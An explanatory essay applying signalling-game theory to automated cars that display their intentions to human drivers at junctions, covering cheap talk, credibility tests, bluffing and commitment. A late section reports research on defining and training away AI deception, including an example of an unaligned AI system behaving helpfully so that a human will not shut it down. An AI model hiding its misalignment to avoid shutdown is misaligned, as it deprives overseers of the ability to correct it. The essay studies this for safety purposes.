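# Signalling games about when an automated agent tells a human what it intends to do

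## What does it mean to treat a stated intention as a signal?

A signalling game is a model from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide. It has two players, a sender and a receiver. The sender knows something that the receiver does not, and sends a message. The receiver draws a conclusion from the message and then acts, and the action matters to both of them. Economists trace the model to Michael Spence's work in the 1970s on education as a sign of ability, and philosophers trace it to David Lewis's 1969 account of how signals acquire meaning by convention. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007), an encyclopedia entry, applies the model to warranties, insurance contracts and the oversized antlers of deer.

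The same model applies when a machine interacts with a person. Suppose an automated car approaches a junction while an oncoming human driver wants to turn left across its path. The car's software has selected a manoeuvre, but the driver cannot see which one. Some engineers propose fitting the car with an external human-machine interface (eHMI), which uses lights, symbols or text on the outside of the vehicle to tell other road users what it will do. The car is then the sender and the driver is the receiver. The car's "intention" is the action it plans to take, and its "payoffs" are numbers that rank the outcomes for it, so neither word implies anything about a mind. A human can also be the sender. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) gives that role to a human whose stated preferences inform a robot.

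### The order of play

The game starts when chance, which game theorists call Nature, picks the sender's type *t*. Both players know the prior probability π(*t*) of each possible type, but only the sender learns which type was picked. The sender then chooses a message *s*. The receiver observes *s*, forms a belief about *t* and chooses an action *a*. This ends the game, and each player receives a payoff *u*(*t*, *s*, *a*), which may depend on all three. At the junction, *t* could be "will go" or "will yield", *s* a word on the display, and *a* the driver's decision to turn or to wait.

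A strategy for the sender is a rule that covers every type, including the types that nature did not draw. The receiver needs the whole rule to make sense of a single message. If μ(*t*, *s*) is the probability that type *t* sends message *s*, Bayes' rule gives the receiver's belief after seeing *s*:

belief in *t* after *s* = μ(*t*, *s*) π(*t*) ÷ the sum of μ(*t′*, *s*) π(*t′*) over all types *t′*

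Suppose that half of the automated cars at a junction will go and half will yield. Every car that will yield displays the word "yielding", but a fault makes one in five of the cars that will go display it too. Out of 100 cars, 60 show the word, and 10 of those will go. A driver who sees the word should therefore lower their estimate of the chance that the car will go from 50% to 10 in 60, or about 17%. If the fault affected half of the cars that will go, the estimate would fall only to 25 in 75, or about 33%, so the same word would carry less information.

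The example relies on the ordinary meaning of an English word, but messages in the basic model start with no meaning. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) describes a sender who sees a coin land heads or tails and reports the result with one of two arbitrary messages. Either pairing of messages with results works equally well, and the players settle on one through trial and feedback. This has some practical importance for vehicle displays, because a coloured strip of light means "I will stop" only if cars that stop show it, cars that do not stop leave it off, and drivers have had the chance to learn this.

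### What counts as an equilibrium

Game theorists predict play by looking for an equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, the basic version, each player's strategy gives that player the highest expected payoff available, taking the other's strategy as it stands. Signalling games need something slightly stronger, because the receiver acts on a belief and the theory has to say which beliefs are allowed. The usual answer is perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 3*, states it as three conditions:

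1. Each type of sender chooses a message that is best for that type, given how the receiver responds to every message.
2. After any message that some type does send, the receiver holds the belief that Bayes' rule gives and takes an action that is best under it.
3. After any message that no type sends, the receiver takes an action that is best under some belief or other.

The third condition is loose because Bayes' rule is undefined for a message with probability zero, where the formula divides zero by zero. If every automated car keeps its display dark, and drivers would read any message on a lit display as a sign that the car will go, then a car that will yield gains nothing by lighting its display. The displays stay dark, and no driver ever finds out that the reading was mistaken. Beliefs about unsent messages can support many equilibria in this way. Theorists have proposed extra conditions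 to rule some of them out, such as the "intuitive criterion", under which the receiver may not attribute an unexpected message to a type that could never gain from sending it.

In a separating equilibrium, different types send different messages, so the receiver learns the type exactly. For example, cars that will go show one symbol and cars that will yield show another. In a pooling equilibrium, all types send the same message, so the driver learns nothing from it. A semi-separating equilibrium falls between these two, because a message changes the probability of each type but leaves some uncertainty.

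Crawford (2019), in *Deceived while Rational?*, points out that equilibrium combines rational choice by each player with the much stronger assumption that the players' beliefs about each other are coordinated. Motorists who have seen thousands of turn indicators may come close to meeting that assumption. A driver seeing an automated car's display for the first time lacks that experience, so an equilibrium describes where the driver's behaviour might settle after long exposure but need not describe the first encounter.

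### Cheap, costly and verifiable messages

How much a message can convey depends on how costly it is and who can send it. Spence's own example is the standard case of a costly signal. A worker of productivity θ acquires an amount of education *s*, an employer who cannot observe θ pays a wage *a*, and in Wolitzky's version the worker ends up with *a* − *s*/θ. The same education therefore reduces a productive worker's payoff by less than an unproductive worker's. Suppose the two possible productivities are 1 and 2, and employers pay 2 to anyone with one unit of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive worker gets 2 − 1 = 1 by studying, which is no better than not studying. The more productive worker gets 2 − ½ = 1.5 by studying and 1 otherwise, so studies. The types separate even though education has taught nobody anything, but this requires half a unit of effort from the more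 productive worker.

The opposite case is cheap talk, which Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, define as messages that do not directly affect payoffs, bind nobody and cannot be checked, but that may affect what the receiver believes. Payoffs depend only on the sender's type and the receiver's action. Cheap talk can still be informative, because the sender has a reason to tell the truth if a receiver acting on a false belief would hurt them both. But there is always a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the sender's message is unrelated to the type and the receiver ignores it, even when both would gain from communicating.

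Verifiable disclosure limits which messages each type can send. Sobel (2007), in *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture slides, writes *M*(*t*) for the set of messages open to type *t*. This set is the same for every type under cheap talk, while rules that require the truth allow each type to report only itself. Sobel's encyclopedia entry describes a case in between, in which a pianist can prove that she plays at least as well as she has just played, but not that she plays no better, since she may have held back.

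A car's external display is close to cheap talk, because showing "yielding" takes no more effort than showing "going" and the display does not control the brakes. Braking early has something of Spence's structure, since a car that intends to go loses time by slowing down, while a car that intends to yield has to slow down anyway. Verification is harder to arrange because the manoeuvre has not happened yet. An inspector could later compare a car's displays with its manoeuvres, and a fine for mismatches would make false messages costly, but the driver at the junction has to decide before that comparison is possible.

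### A plan is not a fact

In Spence's model, a worker's productivity is the same whatever she tells the employer. Much of what an automated car could disclose about its abilities, such as its braking distance, its load or a failed sensor, is likewise unaffected by the message. An intention is different because the sender chooses it and can change it after sending the message.

According to Farrell and Rabin, someone who hears a claim about a fact can ask whether the speaker would want to be believed if it were true, and whether the speaker would want to be believed if it were false. A claim about a plan raises a further question, which has no counterpart for facts, of whether the speaker would still have a reason to carry out the plan if she thought the listener was convinced. Their example is a woman who tells a colleague which restaurant she is going to. If she thinks he believes her, she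 expects to find him there, so her announcement gives her a reason to go.

An intention can be modelled in two ways. One is to treat it as a type. Nature draws "will go" or "will yield" with fixed probabilities, and the car learns the result. The intention is then private information like any other, so every definition above carries over unchanged. This approach suits a car that is too close to the junction to stop, or one whose software doesn't revise a manoeuvre once it has chosen it. The prior can naturally be read as the share of automated cars that yield at junctions of that sort.

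The other treatment makes the intention a plan that the sender chooses. There may then be no private information, in which case both players know the payoffs and the model adds a round of talk before they act. Sobel's entry has a short section on this possibility and notes that such talk can be used to select among equilibria. The driver gets no starting probability from a draw by nature and has to work out what the car will do from what the car stands to gain, allowing for the chance that it will not do what it announced.

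Crawford illustrates the two situations with historical cases. Before D-Day in 1944, the Allies stationed a sham invasion force in the Thames Estuary, in effect sending a message about where they planned to land. During the technology boom around 2000, a stock analyst issued ratings of internet companies, which were messages about the companies' prospects. The Allies could still change where they landed, but the analyst could not change the companies' prospects by rating them. In *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?*, Liu, Sun and Tian (2025) study an automated car and a left-turning driver. They begin with the standard signalling game, in which nature assigns the sender's type, but depart from it on this point by having the car choose its strategy.

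Whether to model an intention as a fixed type or as a plan the sender chooses depends on the encounter. A car eighty metres from the junction can still revise its plan, but by ten metres its intention is nearly fixed and can almost be treated as a type. A model that fixes the intention in advance cannot represent a broken promise, because the sender makes no later decision that could break it. A model in which the sender chooses the plan can represent one, but the modeller must then explain where the driver's beliefs come from.

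### Whether, when and what

An agent with a plan must decide whether to disclose it, when to disclose it and what to disclose. Liu and colleagues treat these as successive questions. The second and third arise only if the agent decides to disclose.

"When" refers to the order of moves, not clock time. Disclosure is pre-emptive if it comes before the human chooses, so that the human can respond to it. A display that lights up half a second before the driver commits to the turn is pre-emptive. One that lights up two seconds earlier in a slower encounter, but after the driver has committed, is not pre-emptive, though it may still explain the car's behaviour.

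Disclosure is truthful if it names the action that the agent plans to take and false if it names another. Timing and content vary independently, so the agent can be early and truthful, early and false, late and truthful, late and false, or silent. Ranking "honest", "early", "deceptive" and "silent" against one another is therefore a mistake, because they are not four separate options. An experiment that compares an early truthful display with no display measures the value of disclosing, but it does not measure the effect of a false display at the same point.

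A stated intention is truthful in this sense if it matches the agent's plan at the time of the statement. Suppose a car displays "yielding" and plans to yield, but then goes because a lorry has come up fast behind it. Its message was truthful, though it did not keep to it. The driver who began to turn in response may not care about the distinction, but a model needs it because a rule against false messages would not constrain this car, while a mechanism that binds the car to its announcement would.

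A truthful message can also mislead. Crawford takes an example from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*, in which the general Kongming lights campfires along the road where he lies in ambush. His fleeing enemy, Cao Cao, assumes the fires are a trick and takes that road into the ambush. The fires truthfully signalled where Kongming was, and they deceived Cao Cao because he expected a lie.

Commitment complicates all three choices. An agent may commit to an action before the other side moves, or to a rule for sending messages before it knows what it will have to report. The model called Bayesian persuasion assumes the second kind of commitment, while cheap talk involves neither.

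### The left turn without messages

An example with invented payoffs shows what disclosure is supposed to achieve. An automated car is going straight through a junction, and a human driver wants to turn left across its path. Both decide at the same moment whether to press ahead or hold back, and the car has no display to show its intention. In each cell, the human's payoff comes first and the car's second.

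| | Human turns | Human waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Car goes** | −10, −10 | 1, 3 |
| **Car yields** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

If they crash, each side loses 10. Whoever passes first gets 3, and whoever lets the other through gets 1, because the junction clears and the wait is short. If both hold back, nothing moves and both get 0.

Two of the four cells are equilibria in which neither side randomizes. If the car goes, the human gets 1 by waiting and −10 by turning. If the human waits, the car gets 3 by going and 0 by yielding. So "car goes, human waits" is stable, and "car yields, human turns" is stable by the same reasoning. The other two cells are not stable, because after a crash either side would rather have held back, and in a stand-off either side would rather have moved.

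In a third equilibrium, both sides act at random. Let *q* be the probability that the car goes. Turning gives the human −10*q* + 3(1 − *q*), which is 3 − 13*q*. Waiting gives 1 × *q* + 0 × (1 − *q*), which is *q*. The human is willing to randomise only if these payoffs are equal, so 3 − 13*q* = *q* and *q* = 3/14, or about 21%. The payoffs are symmetric, so the human also turns with probability 3/14.

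In this mixed equilibrium, both sides press ahead and collide with probability (3/14)² = 9/196, or about 4.6%. Both hold back with probability (11/14)² = 121/196, or about 62%. One side passes while the other waits in only the remaining 34% of encounters. Each side's expected payoff is 3/14, or about 0.21, far below the 1 that a player gets by giving way in either of the other equilibria.

The fraction 3/14, or about 21%, also applies outside the mixed equilibrium. Whatever the driver's belief is based on, the driver should turn if the chance that the car will go is below 3/14 and wait if it is above. When the display's fault affected one going car in five, the chance that a car showing "yielding" would go was 17%, so the driver should turn. When the fault affected half of the going cars, the chance was 33%, so the driver should wait despite the message.

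A crash penalty of only about three times the value of passing first is too low. Raising it to 100 reduces the probability that each side presses ahead to 3/104. Collisions then occur in fewer than one encounter in a thousand, but stand-offs rise to 94%. The larger penalty prevents crashes almost entirely by making both sides wait. It doesn't solve the underlying problem, which is that there are two good outcomes and neither side can tell which one the other has in mind.

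At real junctions, priority rules partly solve this problem by usually favouring the vehicle going straight. If every driver relied on them, "car goes, human waits" would prevail and a display would add little, but drivers do not always do so. Liu and colleagues describe "vehicle face-offs" at left turns, in which both sides repeatedly speed up or slow down at the same time, and they regard this as the main source of danger in such turns. The one-shot game compresses that back-and-forth into a single decision, so its 62% is not a forecast of how often traffic locks up. The size of the possible gain does carry over. A message that led both sides to expect the same orderly outcome would remove both collisions and stand-offs, raising the payoff from 0.21 to 1 for the side that gives way and to 3 for the side that passes first.

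## When is a truthful statement of intention believable?

A display can settle who passes first at the left turn only if the driver believes it. Since a car loses almost nothing by showing a false message, the driver has to consider whether cars with other plans would show the same message. If they would, even a true message gives the driver little reason to act on it.

### Two tests for a costless statement

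Farrell and Rabin turn the listener's questions about a plan into two tests. A statement of intention is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. Baliga and Morris (2002), in *Co-ordination, Spillovers, and Cheap Talk*, write both as inequalities. Let *u*(*a*, *r*) be the speaker's payoff when the speaker takes action *a* and the listener responds with *r*, and let *b*(*a*) be the listener's best response to *a*. An announcement of *a* is self-committing if

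*u*(*a*, *b*(*a*)) > *u*(*a′*, *b*(*a*)) for every other action *a′*

and all the speaker's possible announcements are self-signalling if

*u*(*a*, *b*(*a*)) > *u*(*a*, *r*) for every action *a* and every other response *r*.

The test for self-commitment is to compare the speaker's possible actions with the listener's response held fixed, and the test for self-signalling is to compare the listener's possible responses with the speaker's action held fixed. The table shows both comparisons for the car's payoffs in the left-turn game.

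| Display | Driver believes it: car keeps to it | Driver believes it: car breaks it | Car plans the opposite: driver believes the display | Car plans the opposite: driver disbelieves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Going" | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "Yielding" | 1 | −10 | −10 | 3 |

Both statements pass both tests. A false statement that the driver believes leads to a crash or a stand-off, and the car loses from either. So a car that has persuaded the driver does best by doing what it said, and a car that plans the opposite does worse if the driver believes the display. A driver who knows these payoffs can therefore believe the display.

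The driver must also understand the display. Farrell and Rabin make a "rich-language assumption", under which the listener always understands a message but may not believe it.

The tests also do not determine which of two credible statements the car will make. The car gets 3 if the driver accepts "going" and 1 if the driver accepts "yielding", so it would rather announce that it is going. The driver has the opposite preference and can also make announcements, for example by creeping into the junction. Farrell and Rabin illustrate this problem with a couple who want to spend the evening together but disagree about whether to see an opera or a prize fight. Each partner's announcement passes both tests, but if the announcements conflict, neither settles where the couple will go.

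Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, showed that talk achieves only partial coordination in games of this kind if there is even a small conflict of interest. The left-turn payoffs give an idea of the size of the effect. Let both sides announce "going" or "yielding" at the same moment. If one announces "going" and the other "yielding", both keep their word. Otherwise they fall back on the mixed equilibrium, which gives each of them 3/14. If each announces "going" with probability *g*, neither prefers one announcement to the other when

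3(1 − *g*) + (3/14)*g* = *g* + (3/14)(1 − *g*)

so *g* = 39/50, or 78%. Both sides then announce "going" in 61% of encounters. Talk still helps, because each side's expected payoff rises from 0.21 to about 0.83, and the share of encounters in which exactly one side passes rises from 34% to about 56%.

More rounds of talk would help further. Farrell and Rabin report a theorem of Rabin's that, with enough rounds, each player can expect at least the payoff from the other's favourite equilibrium, which is 1 in the left-turn game. But drivers at a junction rarely have time for many rounds. Farrell and Rabin accept that a rigid social convention may do better than talk when it is unclear who controls the conversation, and a priority rule is such a convention.

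### Aumann's objection

A statement can be self-committing without being self-signalling. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that such a statement is not credible. In Farrell and Rabin's version of his example, two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, each choose to hunt stag or rabbits. Each gets 9 if both hunt stag and 7 if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, she gets 0 and the other gets 8.

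Artemis announces that she will hunt stag. If Calliope believes her and hunts stag too, Artemis gets 9 by keeping her word and 8 by switching to rabbits, so the statement is self-committing. But if Artemis plans to hunt rabbits, she gets 8 when Calliope hunts stag and 7 when Calliope hunts rabbits, so she would still make the same announcement and want Calliope to believe it. Hunting stag is risky for Calliope because she gets 0 if Artemis hunts rabbits. If *p* is the probability that Artemis will hunt stag, Calliope gets 9*p* on average from stag and 8*p* + 7(1 − *p*) from rabbits, so she should hunt stag only if *p* is at least 7/8.

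One reply is that Artemis has no reason to plan on rabbits if she expects Calliope to believe her. But Baliga and Morris describe a case in which a speaker does have a reason to play safe. She thinks the listener will probably ignore her announcement and play safe, but might believe it. So she plays safe too, and makes the announcement anyway in case the listener believes it. Aumann's objection therefore has most force when the speaker doubts that she will be believed.

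Farrell and Rabin concede that the argument has force but suspect that talk would still do a good deal to help the hunters coordinate. They point to competition law, which discourages rival firms from discussing prices. A firm gains if its rival cuts output, whether or not it plans to cut its own, so an invitation to collude can fail the self-signalling test in the same way. Regulators still treat such invitations as dangerous, and Farrell and Rabin think that experimental evidence generally supports the regulators' view.

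Direct tests of Aumann's claim have given mixed results. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, ran an experiment on a variant of the stag hunt, and Baliga and Morris read his results as evidence that self-commitment is what matters when both players know the payoffs. *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* reports other experiments in which talk moved play towards the better equilibrium, but the effect of talk depended on the payoffs. Agreements were fragile when players had a strict preference about their opponent's action, as Aumann had argued. These results suggest that a statement which fails the self-signalling test may still influence people but is a weaker basis for coordination.

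Baliga and Morris show that the self-signalling test becomes much more important when the speaker has private information. In their example, two firms decide whether to invest. Investing costs 90 and returns 100 if both firms invest, but nothing if only one does. Each firm also receives a spillover *x* whenever the other invests. The second firm knows there is a one-in-five chance that the first firm's cost is 110, in which case the first never invests. The second firm's expected gain from investing is then at most 4/5 × 10 − 1/5 × 90 = −10, so without talk neither firm invests.

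The effect of letting the first firm speak depends on the sign of *x*. If *x* is −1, a high-cost firm loses slightly when the other invests, so it admits its high cost. A low-cost firm can therefore announce its low cost credibly, and both firms invest. If *x* is +1, a high-cost firm gains when the other invests, so it claims to have a low cost. The second firm then can't rely on the claim, and no equilibrium includes any investment. Joint investment is more attractive to both firms when *x* is +1 than when it is −1, but they can't arrange it without a credible announcement.

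### A car with a reason to bluff

The left-turn display passed both tests because a car that planned to yield was better off if the driver turned. Some cars may lack that incentive. Consider a junction with two types of automated car. A committed car cannot stop in time. A flexible car can respond to what the driver does, so it goes if the driver waits and brakes if the driver turns. Using the earlier payoffs, with the human's first, the outcomes are:

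| | Human turns | Human waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Committed car** | −10, −10 | 1, 3 |
| **Flexible car** | 3, 1 | 1, 3 |

Both types get 3 if the driver waits and less if the driver turns, so both display "I am going". The flexible car's statement comes true only if the driver acts on it. The statement is self-committing, because going is the car's best choice once the driver waits, but it is not self-signalling, because a car that would brake if the driver turned also gains from being believed.

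Let *p* be the share of committed cars among those displaying "I am going". Waiting gives the driver 1 against either type. Turning gives −10*p* + 3(1 − *p*), which is 3 − 13*p*. The driver should therefore wait only if

3 − 13*p* ≤ 1, or *p* ≥ 2/13

which is about 15%. The corresponding threshold in the simultaneous game was 3/14, or about 21%. It is lower here because a driver who waits for a flexible car no longer risks a stand-off, which makes waiting more attractive.

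If 20% of the cars are committed, the driver waits for every car and gets 1. A driver who could identify each car's type would turn in front of the flexible ones and average 2.6. If only 10% are committed, the driver has no good reason to believe the statement, and so ignores it and turns, for an average of 1.7. One turn in ten then ends in a crash with a committed car whose display was accurate.

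A more realistic crash penalty favours the flexible cars that bluff, because the driver fears the few committed ones. If each side loses 100 in a crash, the threshold falls to 2/103, so the driver should wait even if only 2% of the cars showing the message are unable to stop.

### Why the two types cannot separate

In a separating equilibrium, committed and flexible cars would use different displays. Suppose only committed cars displayed "I am going" and flexible cars displayed "I can stop". Drivers would wait when they saw "I am going" and turn in front of cars displaying "I can stop". A flexible car would then get a payoff of 1 by telling the truth and 3 by displaying "I am going", so it would copy the committed cars. Different words or symbols would not help, because both types would choose whichever display made drivers more likely to wait.

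Baliga and Morris prove a general version of this result. If the listener has only two actions and every type of speaker has the same preference between them, no communication can occur in equilibrium. Some flexible cars could still admit that they can stop, but only if this didn't change what drivers do. With 10 committed cars and 90 flexible ones, up to 35 flexible cars could admit it. If all 35 did, 10 of the 65 cars still displaying "I am going" would be committed, which is exactly 2/13. Drivers are indifferent at that share, and if they turn when indifferent, they turn whichever message they see.

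A third type, the patient car, has different interests. It always yields, perhaps because its software gives way whenever an oncoming vehicle is waiting to turn. It gets 1 if the driver turns and 0 if the driver waits, since both then stand still. It therefore has no reason to hide its plan. If a false "I am going" would make the driver wait, the patient car strictly prefers to display "yielding". If drivers would turn anyway, it gets 1 whichever message it displays.

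The display is useful because some cars are patient. Take 100 cars, of which 50 are patient, 42 flexible and 8 committed. Without displays, the driver would turn every time, for an average payoff of 1.96, and would hit all 8 committed cars. With displays, the patient cars identify themselves and the driver turns safely in front of them. Committed cars make up 16% of the remaining 50, just above the 2/13 threshold, so the driver waits for all 50. The driver's average payoff rises only to 2, but all 8 collisions are avoided. The flexible cars are still bluffing when they signal "I am going", but the driver should heed the signal because enough harmless cars have honestly identified themselves as patient.

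### When some receivers believe everything

The models so far assume that every driver knows how many of the cars are bluffing. Lies rarely succeed against receivers who know this, so standard game theory can't easily explain why anyone lies. *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2003) addresses this problem with a model, based on the D-Day deception, in which messages about intentions have no direct effect on payoffs. Its main change to the standard model is that some players are boundedly rational, meaning that they do not fully work out how the other side will reason. Rational players know that such players exist and adjust to them.

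In some leading cases, Crawford finds an equilibrium in which players do not randomise, and rational players exploit boundedly rational ones without being fooled themselves. In other cases, rational players randomise in equilibrium in a way that protects everyone from exploitation, including the boundedly rational players.

A small game with invented payoffs shows how both can happen. An attacker announces which of two places it will attack, then attacks either one. The defender hears the announcement and defends one place, and the attack succeeds if it comes at the other. If all defenders are rational, they ignore the announcement and the attack succeeds half the time.

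Now suppose 60% of defenders believe every announcement. The attacker announces one place and attacks the other. The rational defenders expect this and stop the attack, but the credulous ones defend the announced place, so the lie succeeds 60% of the time. Telling the truth would succeed only against the rational defenders, or 40% of the time. The attacker therefore keeps lying, even though every rational defender knows the announcement is false.

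If only 20% of defenders are credulous, an attacker who always lies would succeed only 20% of the time. In equilibrium, the attacker lies half the time, and rational defenders choose the announced place with probability 3/8. Across all defenders, the chance of defending the announced place is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 3/8 = 1/2, so the attacker gains nothing by lying more or less often. Credulous defenders are right half the time, as often as rational ones, because the rational majority makes the attacker unpredictable.

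Credulous drivers at the junction do not get this protection. Suppose again that 10% of the cars are committed and the rest flexible, and that one driver in five believes any display. A flexible car that admits it can stop gets 1 from every driver. A flexible car that displays "I am going" gets 3 from a credulous driver, who waits, and 1 from a rational driver, who turns. Its average payoff from bluffing is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4. In the attack game, a predictable liar gives away its target to rational opponents, but a flexible car loses nothing when a rational driver sees through its bluff, because it brakes as it would have if it had been honest. Bluffing therefore raises its average payoff if any drivers are credulous.

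In this example, the rational drivers average a higher payoff than the credulous ones (1.7 against 1), even though they crash in one encounter out of ten and the credulous drivers never crash. If a crash reduced a driver's payoff by 100, the rational drivers would wait too, and the difference between the groups would disappear.

Landi and Colucci (2006), in *Rational and Boundedly Rational Behavior in Sender-receiver Games*, apply similar assumptions to an electorate that decides by majority rule and has interests opposed to the sender's. All the equilibria they find without randomisation are consistent with the sender misleading the voters. They relate the model to the message that Osama bin Laden released just before the 2004 US presidential election. Finding out how far actual people trust a signal that may be false requires empirical evidence, which neither this model nor Crawford's provides.

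### Full disclosure, silence and mixtures

The examples so far suggest that honesty depends on how closely the two sides' interests align. Kazıklı, Gezici and Yüksel (2026), in *Truth Revelation, Information Hiding, or Misinformation*, derive exact conditions for Bayesian persuasion, where the sender cannot depart from its message rule. Their results therefore do not carry over directly to cheap talk.

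If sender and receiver have identical payoffs, there is an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything, a result that Kazıklı and colleagues take from the statistician David Blackwell. They prove that the sender reveals nothing if one side's gain is always the other's loss. They then consider a receiver who gets 1 for guessing the true state correctly and 0 otherwise. If the sender's expected payoff changes smoothly with this receiver's beliefs, the sender reveals either everything or nothing. If the payoff instead jumps when a small change in belief makes the receiver switch actions, the sender can benefit from revealing only part of what it knows.

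With two states, one more likely than the other, the outcome depends on when the sender gains from a wrong guess:

- If the sender never gains from a wrong guess, it reveals the state.
- If it gains from a wrong guess in the less likely state, and by at least as much as it would gain in the more likely state, it reveals nothing. The receiver then always guesses the more likely state.
- In the remaining cases it randomises, sending the same message from both states often enough to leave the receiver undecided.

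In the third case, suppose that 90 of 100 cars are flexible and 10 are committed, and that the sender gains whenever the receiver guesses "committed". If the sender were completely honest, the receiver would make that guess 10 times. The sender does better with a binding rule that sends the message "committed" from all 10 committed cars and from 10 of the flexible ones. A car that sends the message is then equally likely to be either type. In the model, the receiver breaks ties in the sender's favour, and so guesses "committed" 20 times. If one more flexible car sent the message, the receiver would switch to guessing "flexible". Without the binding rule, the other 80 flexible cars would have reason to send the message too, and the receiver would no longer respond to it by guessing "committed".

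Kazıklı and colleagues call this kind of mixing "misinformation". They distinguish it from "truthful information hiding", in which the sender groups several states under one message but never sends different messages from the same state. Grouping also appears in Crawford and Sobel's cheap-talk model, where partly conflicting interests make messages vague. With more than two states, finding the best rule can mean comparing many combinations, but if full disclosure is the best rule without randomising, the sender only needs to check whether mixing some pair of states would do better.

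### What counts as deception

A flexible car that displays "I am going" may carry out exactly what it announced, so comparing its words with its actions will not reveal the bluff. A definition of deception has to take account of what the receiver believes and why the sender acted as it did. Ward and co-authors developed such a definition for structural causal games, which are diagrams showing how chance, decisions and payoffs affect one another. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it. A sender deceives a receiver about a proposition if three conditions hold:

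1. The sender intentionally causes the receiver's decision.
2. The receiver has a false belief about the proposition.
3. The sender does not believe the proposition.

The definition infers belief and intention from behaviour, so it can apply to software. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the proposition to be false. A sender intends an outcome if the outcome explains its choice of policy, meaning that the sender would have been willing to use some other policy if the outcome had been guaranteed anyway.

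One example is a war game. The sender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and it either defends or retreats. The receiver sees this choice and decides whether to attack, scoring 1 for attacking a weak sender or sparing a strong one. The sender gets 2 for avoiding an attack. It also gets 1 for defending if it is strong or retreating if it is weak.

In the equilibrium that Sahbane and colleagues describe, the sender always defends and the receiver attacks only if the sender retreats. A weak sender gets 2 by defending and would get only 1 by retreating, because retreat would provoke an attack. The receiver is right to hold back, since a sender that defends is still strong nine times out of ten. When the sender is weak, all three conditions hold: the receiver acts as though the sender were strong and would have attacked had it known otherwise, the sender defends to prevent the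 attack, and the sender does not believe it is strong.

Under the same definition, the flexible car's bluff is deception when at least 2/13 of the cars showing the message are committed. The driver waits, as they would for a car that could not stop, but would have turned had they known that this car could still brake. The car shows the message to make the driver wait. It therefore deceives the driver about whether it can stop, even though it announced that it was going and then went.

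This result also exposes a weakness in the definition. If 16% of the cars are committed, a driver may think it quite likely that the car can stop and still wait rather than risk it. By the behavioural test, that driver "believes" that the car cannot stop. Caution counts as belief under this test, which matters most where one mistake is much worse than another. If the committed share is below 2/13, the driver turns, so by the same test there is no false belief and no deception, even though the flexible car's display is the same.

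*A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) had earlier defined an incentive to deceive without using belief or intention. Roughly, a sender has this incentive if its influence over the receiver depends on hidden information and the receiver would act differently after seeing that information. This definition also covers lies of omission. In the paper's example, an AI system is equally likely to be aligned or unaligned with a human's preferences, and the human can shut it down. Both types help the human because they value avoiding shutdown far more than acting as they otherwise would. The human leaves both running but would shut down the unaligned type if the human could tell them apart.

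Sahbane and colleagues used the belief-based definition to train simple agents that do not deceive. One method removed the sender's ability to influence the receiver during training. The other, called shielding, checked each candidate policy against the definition and rejected deceptive ones. Both methods produced the best honest policy in the war game. In a second game, the receiver had to bet on a number that only the sender could see, so the sender could score only by influencing the receiver. The first method therefore left the sender with nothing to learn, while shielding still found the best honest policy. Both were toy games with a single round and a receiver with a fixed strategy. Shielding also checked every possible situation, which may not be feasible in larger problems.

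## What changes when the agent discloses before the human acts?

A car that can still brake after displaying "I am going" can bluff. If displaying the message removed the option of braking, and drivers knew this, they would have to believe the message. The effect of a message therefore depends partly on which side first gives up its freedom to change course.

### Leaders and followers

In a Stackelberg game, a leader makes a move that it cannot take back, and a follower sees that move before choosing its own. Game theorists solve the game by backward induction. They first work out the follower's best reply to each possible move, then find the leader's best move given those replies.

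Suppose the automated car commits first at the left turn. The driver's best reply is to wait if the car has committed to going, and to turn if it has committed to yielding. The car therefore gets a payoff of 3 from going and 1 from yielding, so it goes. If the driver commits first instead, perhaps by pulling too far into the junction to stop, the same reasoning gives the driver 3 and the car 1.

| | Car's payoff | Driver's payoff | Collisions and stand-offs |
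|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous choice (mixed equilibrium) | 0.21 | 0.21 | 66% of encounters |
| Car leads | 3 | 1 | None |
| Driver leads | 1 | 3 | None |

Even the follower does better than in the mixed equilibrium, but the leader decides who gets the payoff of 3. The payoffs add up to 4 whoever leads, so a car programmed to maximise the total would have no reason to prefer one outcome to the other. The choice would have to come from a priority rule or the car's designers.

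The advantage also disappears if both sides try to lead, because they crash if each commits to going before seeing what the other has done. Game theorists call this game "chicken", and Şahin Ippoliti (2023) used a version of it in a field study of drivers meeting an apparently automated car at a bottleneck. Acceleration and deceleration cues on the car's external display affected the drivers' choices. This fits the idea that people treat a change of speed as a first move, but it does not show that they regarded the cue as binding.

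### Speaking first and being bound first

Displaying its intention early doesn't by itself make the car the leader, because a flexible car still makes the last decision, and that decision depends on what the driver did, not on what the car displayed. A driver who knows this turns and gets 3, while the car gets the follower's payoff of 1.

Liu and colleagues treat the automated car as the leader whenever it discloses its intention before the driver acts. That is correct only if the disclosure binds the car or the driver assumes that it does. Their model relies on the driver's assumption. The driver believes every display, but the car can still do something else, so it can deceive the driver. They recommend early disclosure because a game in which the straight-going vehicle moves first best fits their traffic data, but those data only record how vehicles moved and don't include any announcements.

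A car may be unable to go back on its message because it is too close to stop or because its software will not revise an announced manoeuvre. Drivers cannot see the software, so they would have to learn from elsewhere how many cars have it. With these payoffs, a driver should wait once as few as 2/13 of the cars showing "I am going" will not stop.

But software that locks a car into going would also stop it from braking for a driver who misread the display and turned. Regulators would be unlikely to approve that. Locking the car into yielding is much safer, because at worst both vehicles stand still. The car can therefore safely make a binding promise only to take the action that gives the human the larger payoff. A car that will always brake when it can has the leader's advantage only when it is too close to stop.

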